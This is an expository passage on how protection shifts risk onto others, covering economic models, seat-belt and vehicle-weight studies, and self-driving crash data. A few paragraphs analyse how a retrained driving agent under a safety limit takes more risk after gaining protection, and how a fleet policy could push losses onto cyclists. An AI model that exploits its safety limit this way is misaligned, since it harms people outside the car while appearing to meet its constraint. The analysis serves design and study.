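Better information doesn't always reduce overprotection either. According to Shogren and Crocker, agents' uncertainty about how much of a hazard they can pass on worsens overprotection if damage is elastic, meaning that it rises more than in proportion to the hazard. If damage is inelastic, reducing that uncertainty makes overprotection worse.

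Shogren and Crocker (1992) point out in *Endogenous Risk and Environmental Policy* that protection can also move a hazard to a later time. The person it harms may have had no chance to respond when the agent made its choice.

### Attackers who choose another target

Protecting one target from terrorism can transfer risk to others because attackers respond to the protection. *Insurance, Self-Protection, and the Economics of Terrorism* (Lakdawalla and Zanjani, 2002) models attackers who divide a fixed budget among several targets to do the most damage. When one target adds guards, money spent attacking it achieves less, so the attackers move some of that money to the other targets.

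Protecting a target makes attacks on it more likely to fail and sends attackers elsewhere. Suppose guards lower one building's chance of suffering a successful attack by 5 percentage points, 2 because attacks fail and 3 because attackers go elsewhere. For small changes among identical targets, the model implies that the other buildings' chances rise by 3 points in total, so the group gains only 2 points. If the guards cost as much as a 4-point reduction in risk is worth, the owner will hire them and the group will be worse off.

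Lakdawalla and Zanjani conclude that owners would choose the right amount of protection if they ignored its effect on the attackers' plans and treated terrorism like an earthquake, which doesn't move to another city when one city strengthens its buildings.

The overprotection can be large when there are many targets. In *Multidefender Security Games*, Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik (2015) analyse a simple case in which each defender has one target and the attacker strikes the least protected one. Suppose there are ten defenders, full protection costs each of them 1, and a successful attack costs its victim 4. Nobody wants to be the weakest target, so all ten pay for full protection. Together they spend 10 to avoid a single loss of 4. The waste in this model grows in proportion to the number of defenders, but Lou and colleagues found that it has an upper bound in a more general version.

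Protection shifts risk onto others only if attackers can see it. LoJack, a hidden tracking device for recovering stolen cars, lowers the risk to other cars instead, because thieves can't tell which cars have it and stealing any car becomes less attractive. Lakdawalla and Zanjani cite a 1998 study by Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt that found benefits to other car owners. Too few people buy the device because the buyer pays for it while other owners share the benefit. By the same reasoning, a window sticker advertising the device would send thieves to cars without one.

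### Fires that spread to the neighbours

A sprinkler in a block of flats protects the neighbours as well as its owner. Muermann and Kunreuther (2007), in *Self-Protection and Insurance with Interdependencies*, model two identical owners whose flats are so close together that a fire in one always spreads to the other. Each flat starts with a probability $p_0$ of a fire breaking out in it. An owner can lower this to $p$ by spending $\gamma(p_0-p)$ on precautions. If the neighbour's probability is $p_j$, owner $i$'s chance of suffering a fire is

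$$p_i+(1-p_i)\,p_j.$$

A fire costs each owner $L$, and the owners have full insurance at a premium equal to their expected loss. The premium falls if an owner takes precautions, so insured owners still have a reason to prevent fires. Each one keeps spending until the cost of a little more prevention, written $\gamma'$, equals its benefit:

$$\gamma'(p_0-p)=(1-p)L\ \text{ if they act separately},\qquad \gamma'(p_0-p)=2(1-p)L\ \text{ if they act together}.$$

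The factor $1-p$ appears because preventing a fire in one flat helps only if the other flat doesn't catch fire anyway. The 2 appears because owners who act together also count the benefit to each other.

Suppose the initial probability of a fire is 20 per cent, a fire costs each owner 100, and lowering the probability by $x$ costs $1000x^2$. An owner with no neighbour would lower it to 15 per cent. Two owners would lower it to 15.8 per cent if they acted separately and to 11.1 per cent if they acted together. Acting together would reduce each owner's total cost, including prevention, from about 30.9 to 28.9.

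One owner's precautions also encourage other owners to take them. A sprinkler is less useful to an owner whose neighbour is careless, since the flat may burn anyway. Muermann and Kunreuther show that this can produce several stable outcomes, some with more prevention than others. Even the best of them falls short of what the owners would choose together.

### When protection does both

Some protection shifts a hazard onto others but also makes it less likely to spread. If a company secures its computers, attackers may turn to another company, but they are also less likely to reach that company through the first one's network. *Protecting shared information in networks* (de Witte, Frasca and colleagues, 2019) models agents who hold one another's confidential information. When attacks were random, the agents always invested too little in security. When attackers chose their targets, the agents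 could invest too much or too little, depending on the shape of the network and how readily information spread through it.

Lou and colleagues also found that the balance depends on how strongly targets affect one another. With weak links between targets, dividing control among more defenders leads to more overprotection. With strong links, a moderate number of defenders can underprotect substantially, while a large number can come close to the best outcome for the group because two opposing errors partly cancel out.

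The same agents can make both mistakes at once. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on AI and cybersecurity, argues that organisations spend too much on private defences that redirect attackers and too little on sharing the signals that help everyone detect attacks. The overspending follows from the paper's model of how attackers choose targets, but the argument about sharing is weaker because it rests on an analogy with results for a single defender.

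### Correcting too much and too little protection

Agents that transfer a hazard to others need a reason to keep it. In the transfer game, protecting itself costs an agent 1 and cuts its expected loss by 2, all of which moves to the other agent. If the agent were charged more than 0.5 for each unit it moved, it would no longer gain by protecting itself. A charge of 1 per unit would make it count the other agent's loss as much as its own. A rule against adding more than 1 unit to anyone else's expected loss would also work, because protection moves 2.

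Bird suggests paying people who accept a hazard instead of charging those who pass it on. A person who passes it on loses the payment, which has the same effect on the decision as a charge. Bird prefers this method because pollution can change hands many times before someone accepts it, and an authority would need to find only the last recipient. But a payment would also attract people to places where they could collect it, and Bird acknowledges that this may be a reason to prefer a charge. Tracking transfers is less of an obstacle in a simulator, where the charge is an extra term in the safety cost.

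Taxing protection itself is a cruder remedy, because it would also discourage useful things. Lakdawalla and Zanjani note that guard dogs may detect drugs as well as bombs, and that background checks on employees serve many purposes besides preventing terrorism. Their alternative is for the government to subsidise terrorism insurance. Owners with more insurance gain less from extra guards, so they buy fewer and push fewer attackers towards their neighbours. This works only if owners treat insurance as a substitute for protection.

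Filterable protection should instead be subsidized or required. In the filter game, a subsidy of slightly more than 1 makes protecting the better choice for both agents. If they funded it through an equal levy on each, both would still end up at 3. Requiring both to protect gives the same result. Building codes work this way, as do owners' associations that require smoke alarms or sprinklers in every flat.

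Muermann and Kunreuther also consider restricting insurance with a compulsory deductible, the part of a loss that the owner must pay. This can encourage prevention, but it leaves owners with a risk they would rather insure. Under their formula, fires in the fire example are too common for the deductible to be worthwhile, and a sprinkler requirement would be better. They also cite a study of Swiss building insurance in which local monopolies, which can coordinate prevention across a whole canton, charged premiums 70 per cent lower than those of competing insurers. The monopolies spent more on fire prevention and had much lower rates of damage. The monopolies differed from the competing insurers in other ways too, so prevention may account for only part of the gap in premiums.

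### Agents that learn

These models mostly assume that agents know how large the hazard is and how protection changes it, and that each agent responds optimally to what the others do. Lakdawalla and Zanjani also assume that targets commit to their protection before attackers act. A car that learns by trial and error starts without this information about the hazard. Crashes may be too rare for it to learn that a manoeuvre prevents them, and other cars may change their behaviour while it is still learning.

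Agents need little knowledge in the two invented games, because each has a choice that is better for itself whatever the other does. An agent that can reliably compare its own costs will probably find that choice. The fire model is less predictable, because learners could settle on any of several stable outcomes depending on where they started. Some of Lou and colleagues' cases have no stable outcome, so defenders who keep responding to one another could repeat the same cycle of choices without settling.

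A safety limit also changes when agents in the transfer game protect themselves. The economists' agents do so whenever it leaves them better off, but an agent in a CMDP has no reason to give up reward for safety once it is within its limit. If each agent's limit allows an expected loss of up to 4, neither needs to protect itself, and the wasteful outcome doesn't arise.

The agents can't both meet a limit of 3, because their expected losses always add up to 8 and protection only moves losses between them. Suppose protection reduces an agent's reward by 1. An agent then protects itself once its multiplier passes 0.5. Soon both do, and both still have an expected loss of 4. Their multipliers keep rising, and if more protection of the same kind were available, they would use that too. The only solution is to reduce the hazard itself, but an engineer watching one car might conclude that it needed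 still more protection.

A company that trains a single policy for all its cars, and judges it by their average loss, can avoid this waste within its own fleet, because moving a loss from one of its cars to another doesn't lower the average. The policy can still lower the average by moving losses to cyclists or to other companies' cars.

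## What road studies show about protected drivers and the people around them

The economists' models predict that people will protect themselves too much whenever their protection shifts a hazard onto others. Traffic records help show how often this shift happens, because carmakers have added protection since the 1960s and police have recorded who died. Protecting a driver can endanger other people in two ways. The driver may feel safer and take less care, which researchers call *risk compensation*. The protection may also be dangerous in itself, as a heavy car is to whatever it hits, however carefully its owner drives. Most later studies have found much less risk compensation than the idea's best-known advocate claimed. The danger from heavy vehicles is better established and doesn't depend on drivers changing their behavior.

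### Peltzman's claim about safer cars

In the mid to late 1960s the US government made several safety features compulsory in new cars. Econlib lists seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns, penetration-resistant windscreens, dual braking systems and padded instrument panels. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been about 20 per cent higher without such devices. A 1975 study by the economist Sam Peltzman found no reduction in road deaths from them.

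Peltzman fitted equations to US road deaths over time and used them to estimate what the death rate would have been without the new safety rules. The actual rate was almost the same. The Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes the result he was most confident of, that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate".

In his explanation, drivers trade safety for time. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) describes a model in which drivers choose a "driving intensity". Riskier driving saves time, which they can use to earn money, but makes a crash more likely. In the notation used earlier, a driver's own risk is $p\,h_e$, the expected number of collisions times the average harm to the driver in each. A seat belt lowers $h_e$, so a higher $p$ becomes worth accepting. The belt does not protect pedestrians, whose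 risk rises with $p$. Peltzman's figures fitted this pattern. The rules appeared to have saved some car occupants while causing more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

If Peltzman was right, the risk shifted onto others was as large as the reduction in drivers' own risk. Robertson examined the assumptions, model and data and found the conclusion unwarranted. One weakness was that Peltzman's death rates combined different kinds of road users. Motorcyclists, for instance, count as people outside cars, and their deaths can rise simply because more people ride. When the equations account for motorcycles separately and omit some doubtful proxies, the results indicate that regulation did reduce deaths.

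Other critics challenged Peltzman's statistics. According to *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, his equations were too unstable to give useful predictions, and his comparisons over time and between places gave conflicting results for important factors. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the basic model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offset, but the engineering benefits of the safety devices appeared to be much larger.

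In Peltzman and Strong's interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman later called his study "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask an undergraduate who handed it in today to redo it. He also maintained that his critics accept the basic theory and dispute only how large the response is in particular cases. That isn't quite fair to Robertson, who thought the evidence was against the theory as well, but most of the later research is about the size of the response.

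### How much of the added safety drivers use up

Hedlund, who reviewed the subject in the Haddon Memorial Lecture of 2000, describes risk compensation as the hypothesis that people "use up" additional safety through riskier actions. Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, gives a simple way to express how much they use up:

$$\Delta S_{\text{act}}=(1+f)\,\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$$

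Here $\Delta S_{\text{eng}}$ is the percentage improvement in safety that engineers would expect if nobody changed their behaviour, and $\Delta S_{\text{act}}$ is the actual improvement. The feedback parameter $f$ is 0 if behaviour doesn't change and −1 if changes in behaviour cancel the whole benefit. If $f$ is between −1 and 0, the safety measure helps less than expected. If $f$ is below −1, the measure reduces safety, and if $f$ is above 0, it helps more than expected. Evans avoids the term "risk compensation" because it suggests that people can respond in only one direction.

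He sorted published studies by the range in which $f$ probably falls. Most were too uncertain for a precise value.

| Change | Probable range of $f$ |
|---|---|
| Side-guard beams hidden inside car doors | Very close to 0 |
| Seat-belt laws | −0.1 to 0.2 |
| Studded tyres | −1 to 0 |
| Anti-lock brakes | −1 to 0 |
| Painted pedestrian crossings | Below −1 |

Drivers notice better brakes every day, so they can change how they drive in response, which they can't do with a beam they don't know about. One study predicted that anti-lock brakes on every car in Germany would cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 per cent. When researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers cars with or without these brakes, the brakes made some types of crash rarer and others more common, but the total did not change. The drivers with anti-lock brakes seemed to take less care on snow and ice. The additional crashes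 were milder than the ones avoided, so Evans judges that the brakes still reduced harm, though by less than expected.

Evans and a colleague, Herman, measured this kind of response directly in an experiment. Drivers waited at a crossroads on private roads and decided when an approaching car was too close to cross in front of. The experimenters could restrict the waiting car's acceleration. With full acceleration, the car got across with half a second more to spare, but drivers then accepted gaps that were 0.37 seconds shorter, using up about three-quarters of the gain. The approaching driver also ends up with slightly more clearance if the crossing goes to plan, but has the same brakes and 0.37 seconds less in which to stop if the crossing car stalls halfway.

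In a five-year study, drivers hit 177 pedestrians at 400 painted crossings and 31 at 400 unpainted ones. More people used the painted crossings, but the risk per pedestrian was still about twice as high there. Evans suggests that the paint made pedestrians feel secure without making drivers more careful. The people harmed were the ones who had relaxed, so this is a failed safety measure rather than a case of shifting risk onto others.

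The parameter $f$ doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose a seat belt halves a driver's chance of dying in a crash and the driver responds by having 10 per cent more crashes. The driver's risk of dying is then $0.5\times1.1=0.55$ of what it was, a fall of 45 per cent instead of 50, so $f$ is −0.1, which is within Evans's range for seat-belt laws. Pedestrians get no benefit from the belt and face 10 per cent more crashes. A response that is almost negligible for drivers could therefore be serious for the people they might hit, and researchers have to count deaths outside the car to find out whether it occurs.

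### Deaths outside the car after seat-belt laws

Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, studied the United States from 1983 to 1997, when almost every state introduced a seat-belt law. They separated the deaths of car occupants, about 35,000 a year, from those of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, about 5,000 a year. Seat belts protect only the occupants, so extra deaths in the other group would be a sign that belted drivers were taking less care.

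Places where more people wore seat belts had more deaths per mile, both inside and outside cars. This seems to support Peltzman, but people are more likely to wear a belt where driving is dangerous, so the danger may have caused the belt use. Cohen and Einav therefore used only the changes in belt use that the new laws caused. Primary enforcement laws, which let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt, raised use by about 22 percentage points. Secondary enforcement laws, which let police fine unbelted drivers only if they had stopped them for something else, raised it by about 11.

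Each additional percentage point of seat belt use saved an estimated 136 occupants' lives a year. Deaths among people outside cars did not change by a statistically significant amount, and neither did the number of accidents in a smaller set of 17 states.

The lack of a significant change doesn't rule out some compensation. The version of the analysis that gives the figure of 136 also gives an estimate of roughly 18 extra deaths per percentage point among people outside cars, with a margin of error from about 18 fewer to 54 more. A second version, which measures proportional changes, gives a small decrease instead. Deaths outside cars would have to rise by about 136 per percentage point to cancel the benefit as Peltzman described. These figures make that very unlikely, but an offset of a third is still possible.

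More years of data have not changed the result much. In *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022) reproduced the original estimates of the laws' effects, extended the data to 2019 and added a newer statistical method designed for laws that take effect at different times. Primary enforcement was associated with 5 to 9 per cent fewer deaths among occupants, and most of their analyses again found no change in deaths outside the car. However, when they gave populous states more weight, three of four analyses showed more deaths outside cars after states moved from secondary to primary enforcement. Risk compensation would produce such an increase, but the increase appears only under some analytical choices.

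Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, are more inclined to believe that protection changes drivers' behaviour a lot. They point out that crash tests and studies of crash victims suggest seat belts reduce deaths by 40 to 60 per cent, while studies of whole states suggest about 10 per cent. They think the higher figures are inflated, partly because those studies ignore drivers who take more risks when protected, and partly because careful people are more likely to wear belts.

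Much of that gap arises because the higher figures describe a person who goes from never wearing a belt to always wearing one, whereas a law changes the behaviour of only some drivers. With a belt that cuts the risk of death by 45 per cent and a law that raises use from 31 to 53 per cent, deaths should fall by about 11 or 12 per cent if nobody drives differently. The observed fall of 5 to 9 per cent is still smaller. Compensation could explain the difference, but so could reckless drivers who still don't wear belts and have more than their share of crashes. If compensation were the main reason, deaths outside cars should have risen clearly, and mostly they did not.

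The response may be stronger where people have more to gain from risk. In *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, Pope and Tollison (2010) studied NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, before and after a major safety regulation introduced a restraint that protects the driver's head and neck in a crash. *More Peltzman Effects in NASCAR* (2009) notes that Pope and Tollison's data cover the restraint's introduction. They found strong evidence of more accidents on the track and more danger to spectators and pit crews, whom the device did not protect. The finding shows that protected drivers can shift risk onto others, but it is a poor guide to how much ordinary drivers do so, because driving closer to the limit wins places for a racing driver but saves a commuter perhaps a minute.

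Newer devices also appear to keep most of their benefit. Maheshri, Winston and Wu (2026) found in *AI at the Wheel* that driver-assistance systems, which warn the driver or intervene to avoid a crash, reduced a motorist's risk of any accident by 11 to 14 per cent and of a fatal single-vehicle accident by about a third. These figures come from actual driving, so they include the effect of any drivers becoming careless. Drivers' responses probably vary by device. iHLS's *Not All Driver Assistance Systems Improve Behavior Equally, Study Finds* reports on a study of data from nearly 200,000 vehicles, in which blind-spot detection and warnings of lane departure or forward collision affected driving habits differently.

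For ordinary drivers wearing seat belts, the best estimate of the offset is close to zero, and it is very unlikely to cancel the lives saved. Anti-lock brakes and faster acceleration differ from seat belts because drivers can use the added margin to their advantage, for example by braking later or taking a smaller gap.

### Heavier vehicles move the harm

A heavy vehicle endangers others even if its owner drives no differently. In *Pounds that Kill*, Anderson and Auffhammer (2011) used police records from eight US states, covering 4.8 million vehicles in two-vehicle collisions, to estimate how a vehicle's weight affects the people inside it and the people in the other vehicle. To estimate both effects, they counted each vehicle twice, once as the "struck" vehicle and once as the "striking" one, regardless of who was at fault.

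An extra 1,000 pounds (about 450 kg) of weight in the striking vehicle raised the chance of a death in the struck vehicle by 0.11 percentage points, or 47 per cent of the average risk. That estimate allows for the weight of the struck vehicle, the drivers' age and sex, seat-belt use, road conditions and the city where the collision happened. In similar comparisons, an extra 1,000 pounds in the struck vehicle lowered the chance of a death inside it by about 0.10 percentage points. Extra weight therefore raised the risk to people in the other vehicle by about as much as it lowered the risk to the heavier vehicle's own occupants.

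Perhaps heavy vehicles simply attract aggressive drivers who have worse crashes. Anderson and Auffhammer tested this in three ways:

- They looked at collisions between vehicles of nearly equal weight. If aggressive drivers were the cause, collisions between two heavy vehicles should be deadlier than those between two light ones. An extra 1,000 pounds in both vehicles made almost no difference, with an estimate of 2 per cent fewer deaths.
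- They compared different versions of the same model, since a redesign often changes a car's weight but probably not the kind of person who buys it. The increase was 58 per cent, compared with 47 per cent for the same set of collisions under the main method.
- They used passengers as a source of extra weight, at 164 pounds each. Per 1,000 pounds, the increase was 46 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for the vehicle's own weight in the same collisions.

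None of the three tests is conclusive on its own. For example, people carrying passengers may drive differently. But a bias that affected all three in the same way would be unusual.

The researchers then put a price on the exported risk. Let $\beta$ be the added chance of a death in the other vehicle per 1,000 pounds, $w-w_0$ the extra weight in thousands of pounds compared with some lighter vehicle, and $P$ the yearly chance of being in a multi-vehicle collision. The expected number of additional deaths in other vehicles each year is

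$$\beta\,(w-w_0)\,P = 0.0011\times1.766\times0.0365\approx0.000071.$$

The estimate compares an average 2005 model, at 3,616 pounds, with the lightest car on sale, at 1,850 pounds. The extra weight accounts for about one additional death a year for every 14,000 such vehicles. At $5.8 million per life, the value the US Department of Transportation used, each vehicle imposes a cost of $411 a year on other people, and the whole fleet imposes $93 billion. Including three-vehicle collisions brings the total to $101.6 billion. Adding deaths of pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists hit by cars raises it to $151 billion, but that last addition counts all such deaths, not only those due to extra weight.

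The people inside heavier vehicles gain protection, so these totals are not a net loss. Anderson and Auffhammer expect a lighter fleet might change total deaths very little. As in the transfer game, the waste is mostly the money everybody spends on protection, here on buying and fuelling larger vehicles. Anderson and Auffhammer compare this to stadium spectators who all stand up and see no better than when they were sitting.

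Liability law does little to discourage people from driving heavy cars. A driver usually has to pay only if negligent, and owning a heavy car isn't negligence. Even a driver who is liable can seldom cover the loss. When Anderson and Auffhammer's study appeared, 44 states required drivers to carry $25,000 or less of insurance for each person injured, and two more required none. They propose a tax per mile that rises with the car's weight, or a petrol tax of $1.08 a gallon as a simpler approximation.

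Maheshri and Winston object that the data include only vehicles that crashed, so the study can't show how weight affects the chance of crashing, and its estimates may not equal the total effect of weight on deaths. The objection is fair, because heavier vehicles would be less dangerous to others than the 47 per cent suggests if their weight made them crash less often. But the available evidence suggests that heavier vehicles crash more often. Anderson and Auffhammer cite an older finding that 4,000-pound vehicles had accident rates 39 per cent higher than 2,000-pound ones. They also cite White (2004) and Anderson (2008), who estimated that light trucks (pickups, SUVs and minivans) were 13 to 45 per cent more likely than cars to be in a multi-vehicle collision. This could be because they take longer to brake, because careless drivers are more likely to buy them, or because owners drive less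 carefully when they feel protected. In that last case, both the vehicle's weight and the owner's driving would endanger other people.

Light trucks endanger people in other vehicles for reasons besides their weight. Anderson (2008) found that they raised the chance of a death in the other vehicle by about 60 per cent. In the later study, being hit by a light truck rather than a car of the same weight raised that chance by 40 per cent, perhaps because of the truck's stiff frame or the height of its front end. The frame gave the truck's own occupants little or no extra protection. Some of the 40 per cent may reflect how people who choose trucks drive, since the three tests covered only weight.

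### Whether newer vehicles are still as dangerous to others

Design changes have since removed part of the danger. Older SUVs and pickups could climb over the bonnet of a small car because their bumpers and energy-absorbing structures were so high. Manufacturers have brought these structures into line with those of cars. According to *Vehicle size and weight*, from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, car occupants were 59 per cent more likely to die in a collision with an SUV than with another car in 2009–12, 28 per cent more likely in 2013–16, and no more likely by 2017–22. Pickups improved less, going from 2.5 times as likely as cars to cause deaths in cars to a little under twice as likely, according to Carscoops.

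The change in structure is close to filterable protection, but it didn't change the effect of mass. IIHS's *Supersizing vehicles offers minimal safety benefits* (2025) finds that choosing an extra-heavy vehicle no longer makes its occupants noticeably safer. According to Motor1, among SUVs and pickups above the average weight of 4,000 pounds, each additional 500 pounds was associated with one fewer death per million registered vehicles a year inside the heavier vehicle and up to seven more in the cars it hit. A very heavy vehicle already outweighs most others on the road, so its occupants gain little from more weight. Below the average, extra weight still protected the people inside.

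The added risk to others can be several times the owner's gain in safety, so a rating based only on occupants' deaths would miss most of the effect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) now also publishes an "other-driver death rate", which counts drivers of other vehicles killed in crashes with a given model. *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* (IIHS, 2026) is the second report to include it. The rate reflects both a model's physical danger and its owners' habits, and the same report attributes the poor record of sports and muscle cars mainly to how people drive them.

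Lining up SUV bumpers with those of cars has helped pedestrians less than it has helped people in cars. BikeRadar's *You are 44% more likely to be fatally injured* describes research in which a pedestrian or cyclist was 44 per cent more likely to die if hit by an SUV than by an ordinary car. For children under ten, the increase was 130 per cent. The researchers estimate that replacing every SUV with a car would reduce pedestrian and cyclist deaths in car crashes by 17 per cent in the United States and 8 per cent in Europe. *Effect of vehicle size on pedestrian and cyclist fatalities* (Flint, 2025) summarises a British study by Goodman, Edwards and Laverty, which also found more severe injuries from SUVs, with the strongest effect in children.

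For pedestrians, a vehicle's shape probably matters more than its weight. By the momentum formula given earlier, a 1,500 kg car changes the velocity of an 80 kg pedestrian by about 95 per cent of their relative speed, and a 2,000 kg car by about 96 per cent. Electric cars provide a rough check because they are usually heavier than petrol cars of similar shape. In *EVs aren't more dangerous to pedestrians, but SUVs are, study finds*, midian182 reports that Zia Wadud and colleagues at the University of Leeds found electric cars no more dangerous to pedestrians than conventional cars, but SUVs more dangerous. A penalty based only on the ego vehicle's mass would capture the danger to other cars but miss most of the danger to pedestrians.

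### Slow cars, hard braking and extra traffic

Caution can also put other people at risk. Suppose cars on a motorway travel at 110 km/h, with ten in each kilometre. Over a 10 km stretch, 10 of them will pass a car travelling at 100 km/h, and about 37 will pass one travelling at 80 km/h. A car at 80 km/h has roughly half the energy of one at 110 km/h, so its driver is likely to be hurt less badly after hitting a barrier, but more people have to brake or change lanes to get round it.

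Charles Lave argued in 1985 that this effect is large enough to show in national statistics. He compared US states and found that death rates followed the spread of drivers' speeds, not the average speed. On that view, a driver who goes much slower than everyone else is a hazard, as is one who goes much faster, and speed limits should aim to keep traffic at similar speeds.

The comparison can't establish this, for a reason that takes one line of algebra. Suppose each driver's risk depends only on that driver's own speed $s$ and rises with its square. Average risk in a state is then proportional to

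$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]=\mu^2+\sigma^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the average speed and $\sigma^2$ the variance, a measure of spread. If everyone drives at 100, the average risk is 10,000 units. If half drive at 80 and half at 120, it is 10,400. The state with the wider spread has more deaths even though no slow driver has endangered anyone, and the slow drivers are the safest people in it. Lave also measured spread as the gap between the average speed and the speed that 85 per cent of drivers stay below. That gap says much more about fast drivers than slow ones. And roads with many junctions or a mix of cars and lorries may have both varied speeds and more crashes for other reasons.

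So the case against slow driving rests more on how overtaking works than on these statistics. The evidence about sudden stops is somewhat better. Evans describes Kahane's study of rear-end crashes, in which a seven-year-old car involved in a crash was about 30 per cent less likely than a new one to have been hit from behind. Another study found that drivers of newer cars braked harder at traffic lights. Evans thinks better brakes are probably the main reason for the pattern.

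Warnings can backfire in a similar way. Traffic lights in Israel blinked green for the last two or three seconds to warn drivers of the change, but crashes increased. Some drivers decided early to go through and then changed their minds, which led to more rear-end collisions. An automated car that keeps revising its estimate of whether it is safe to proceed might create a similar risk for the car behind, although nobody has shown this from the traffic-light studies.

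A driver adds some risk for others just by being on the road. Suppose each pair of drivers in an area has the same small chance $q$ of colliding in a year. A new driver who joins $n$ others can expect $nq$ collisions, and each of the others can expect $q$ more, which also adds up to $nq$. The new driver therefore adds as many expected collisions for the others as he or she faces, even if the new driver is never at fault.

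Aaron Edlin and Pinar Karaca-Mandic tried to measure this cost in 2006 with data on insurance premiums and payouts in US states. They estimated that one typical additional driver in California, where traffic is dense, raised other people's insurance costs by between $1,725 and $3,239 a year, depending on the model. The effect appeared quite small in states with little traffic. These estimates compare the road with and without the additional driver. A study that compares a careful driver with a careless one leaves this cost out because both drivers are on the road. A safety cost that compares two ways of making a trip would also leave it out if it didn't account for whether the car needs to make the trip.

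### What a trained agent would do with more protection

The findings about weight also apply to automated vehicles. If a company fits a heavier battery to a self-driving car and leaves its driving policy unchanged, the people inside will be better protected in a collision with another car, and the people in the other car will be worse off. A safety measure based only on the self-driving car's own change in velocity would record the improvement but not the added harm to the others.

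Risk compensation doesn't carry over directly to AI agents, because a policy that has stopped learning can't come to feel safer. But if its designers retrain it with the new protection, an agent can learn to take more risks, like Peltzman's driver, without any psychology. Suppose a limit allows a car an expected harm to itself of 2 units per 10,000 trips, each collision does it 1 unit of harm, and faster, riskier driving earns more reward. The best policy will average 2 collisions per 10,000 trips. If a new bumper halves the harm to the car in each collision, the same limit allows 4 collisions, and the retrained policy will average 4 if the extra risk still earns reward. The expected harm to the car stays at 2 units, but the risk to other people doubles if each collision harms them as much as before.

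In Evans's terms, $f$ is exactly −1 for this agent. Cohen and Einav mention the psychologist Gerald Wilde's theory of risk homeostasis, in which people adjust their driving to keep their risk at a fixed target level. Evidence on seat belts counts heavily against the theory for human drivers. But the theory does describe an agent in a CMDP whose limit keeps it from earning more reward, because the limit acts as the target.

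The agent would not respond this way if it were already well within its limit, or if riskier driving earned it nothing. If it had a fixed penalty on its own harm instead of a limit, it might offset some, all or more than all of the bumper's benefit, depending on how quickly its reward rises with risk. Designers can prevent the response by halving the limit when they fit the softer bumper, or by setting a separate limit on harm to others. They could also limit the number of collisions, which the bumper doesn't change.

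Better acceleration raises the same problem at a junction. In Evans and Herman's experiment, human drivers gave up 0.37 of the half-second that better acceleration gained them and kept the rest as a safety margin. An agent rewarded for shorter waits, and limited only by a fixed minimum margin for clearing the approaching car, would give up the whole half-second.

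## Self-driving cars: low crash rates and the hazards they do not count

An automated car that leaves long gaps, halts at every stop sign and brakes when in doubt should seldom hit anything, but it may surprise the driver behind. If it does, its caution shifts the risk of a rear-end crash onto that driver. Crash records can show how often automated cars are hit from behind on real roads, but not why, because they don't include the safety cost, if any, that the software was trained to limit.

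### Hits from behind

The early evidence looked bad for automated cars. *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021) used the crash reports that California required from every company testing such cars between October 2014 and March 2020. Other vehicles hit the test cars from behind 17.2 times per million miles of automated driving, compared with 3.6 for human drivers. The human rate came from a study that had put cameras and sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 American drivers, so it included small bumps that nobody reports to the police.

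Part of the gap comes from where the companies tested, which was mainly on busy streets, where human drivers also get hit more often. Cars in the human study were hit 6.6 times per million miles in urban areas and 7.6 times in business and industrial areas. Waymo's cars, tested mostly around suburban Mountain View, were hit 10.4 times per million miles, and the margin of error on that figure overlaps with the one for human drivers in business areas. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, tested in downtown San Francisco, where its cars were hit 43.6 times per million miles. Goodall could not rule out that the city's density explained Cruise's rate.

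The hits divided almost evenly between test cars that had stopped (58) and test cars that were moving (55). Human drivers seldom get hit while stopped, so the two halves compare very differently with the human record:

| Hits from behind per million miles | While stopped | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test cars | 8.9 | 8.4 |
| Human drivers, urban areas | 0.0 | 6.9 |
| Human drivers, business and industrial areas | 1.8 | 6.5 |

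Only the difference for stopped cars is statistically significant. Goodall concludes that if the cars' behaviour contributed, the likely cause was when and where they stopped, not how hard they braked. For example, a car that stops completely before turning right at a red light may surprise a driver who expected it to roll through. Many of the test cars were turning right when another vehicle hit them, but the study of human drivers had no comparable figure. The driver behind is usually at fault in such a crash, but whether the car exported risk depends on expected harm, not fault.

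Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, puts more of the blame on phantom braking, which the driver behind has no reason to expect. Goodall's figures give this little support for the test cars as a whole, but Cruise may be an exception. Of its 67 hits, 47 came while the car was moving, a rate of roughly 30 per million miles, compared with an upper estimate of 18.3 for human drivers in urban areas. However, in some of those cases a safety driver had just taken over, and downtown San Francisco is unusually hard to drive in, even for an urban area. The table may also understate braking's role, because a car that brakes sharply to a halt and gets hit a second later would probably count as stopped.

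Individual crashes also provide some evidence. The Washington Times (2024) reported that NHTSA opened an investigation into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two of its cars braked suddenly and motorcycles ran into the back of them. Two crashes are too few to estimate a rate, but a motorcyclist who hits a car is likely to be hurt far worse than anyone inside it.

### Fifty million driverless miles

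The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety published a much larger comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA about crashes between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed many duplicates, along with incidents that happened off public roads, under human control or without a real crash, leaving 736.

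These incidents were hard to compare with human crashes because companies had to report even a scratch, while human drivers report only about half of their crashes to the police. So the researchers read the account of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had carried no expensive sensors or prominent company name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159 incidents (22 per cent).

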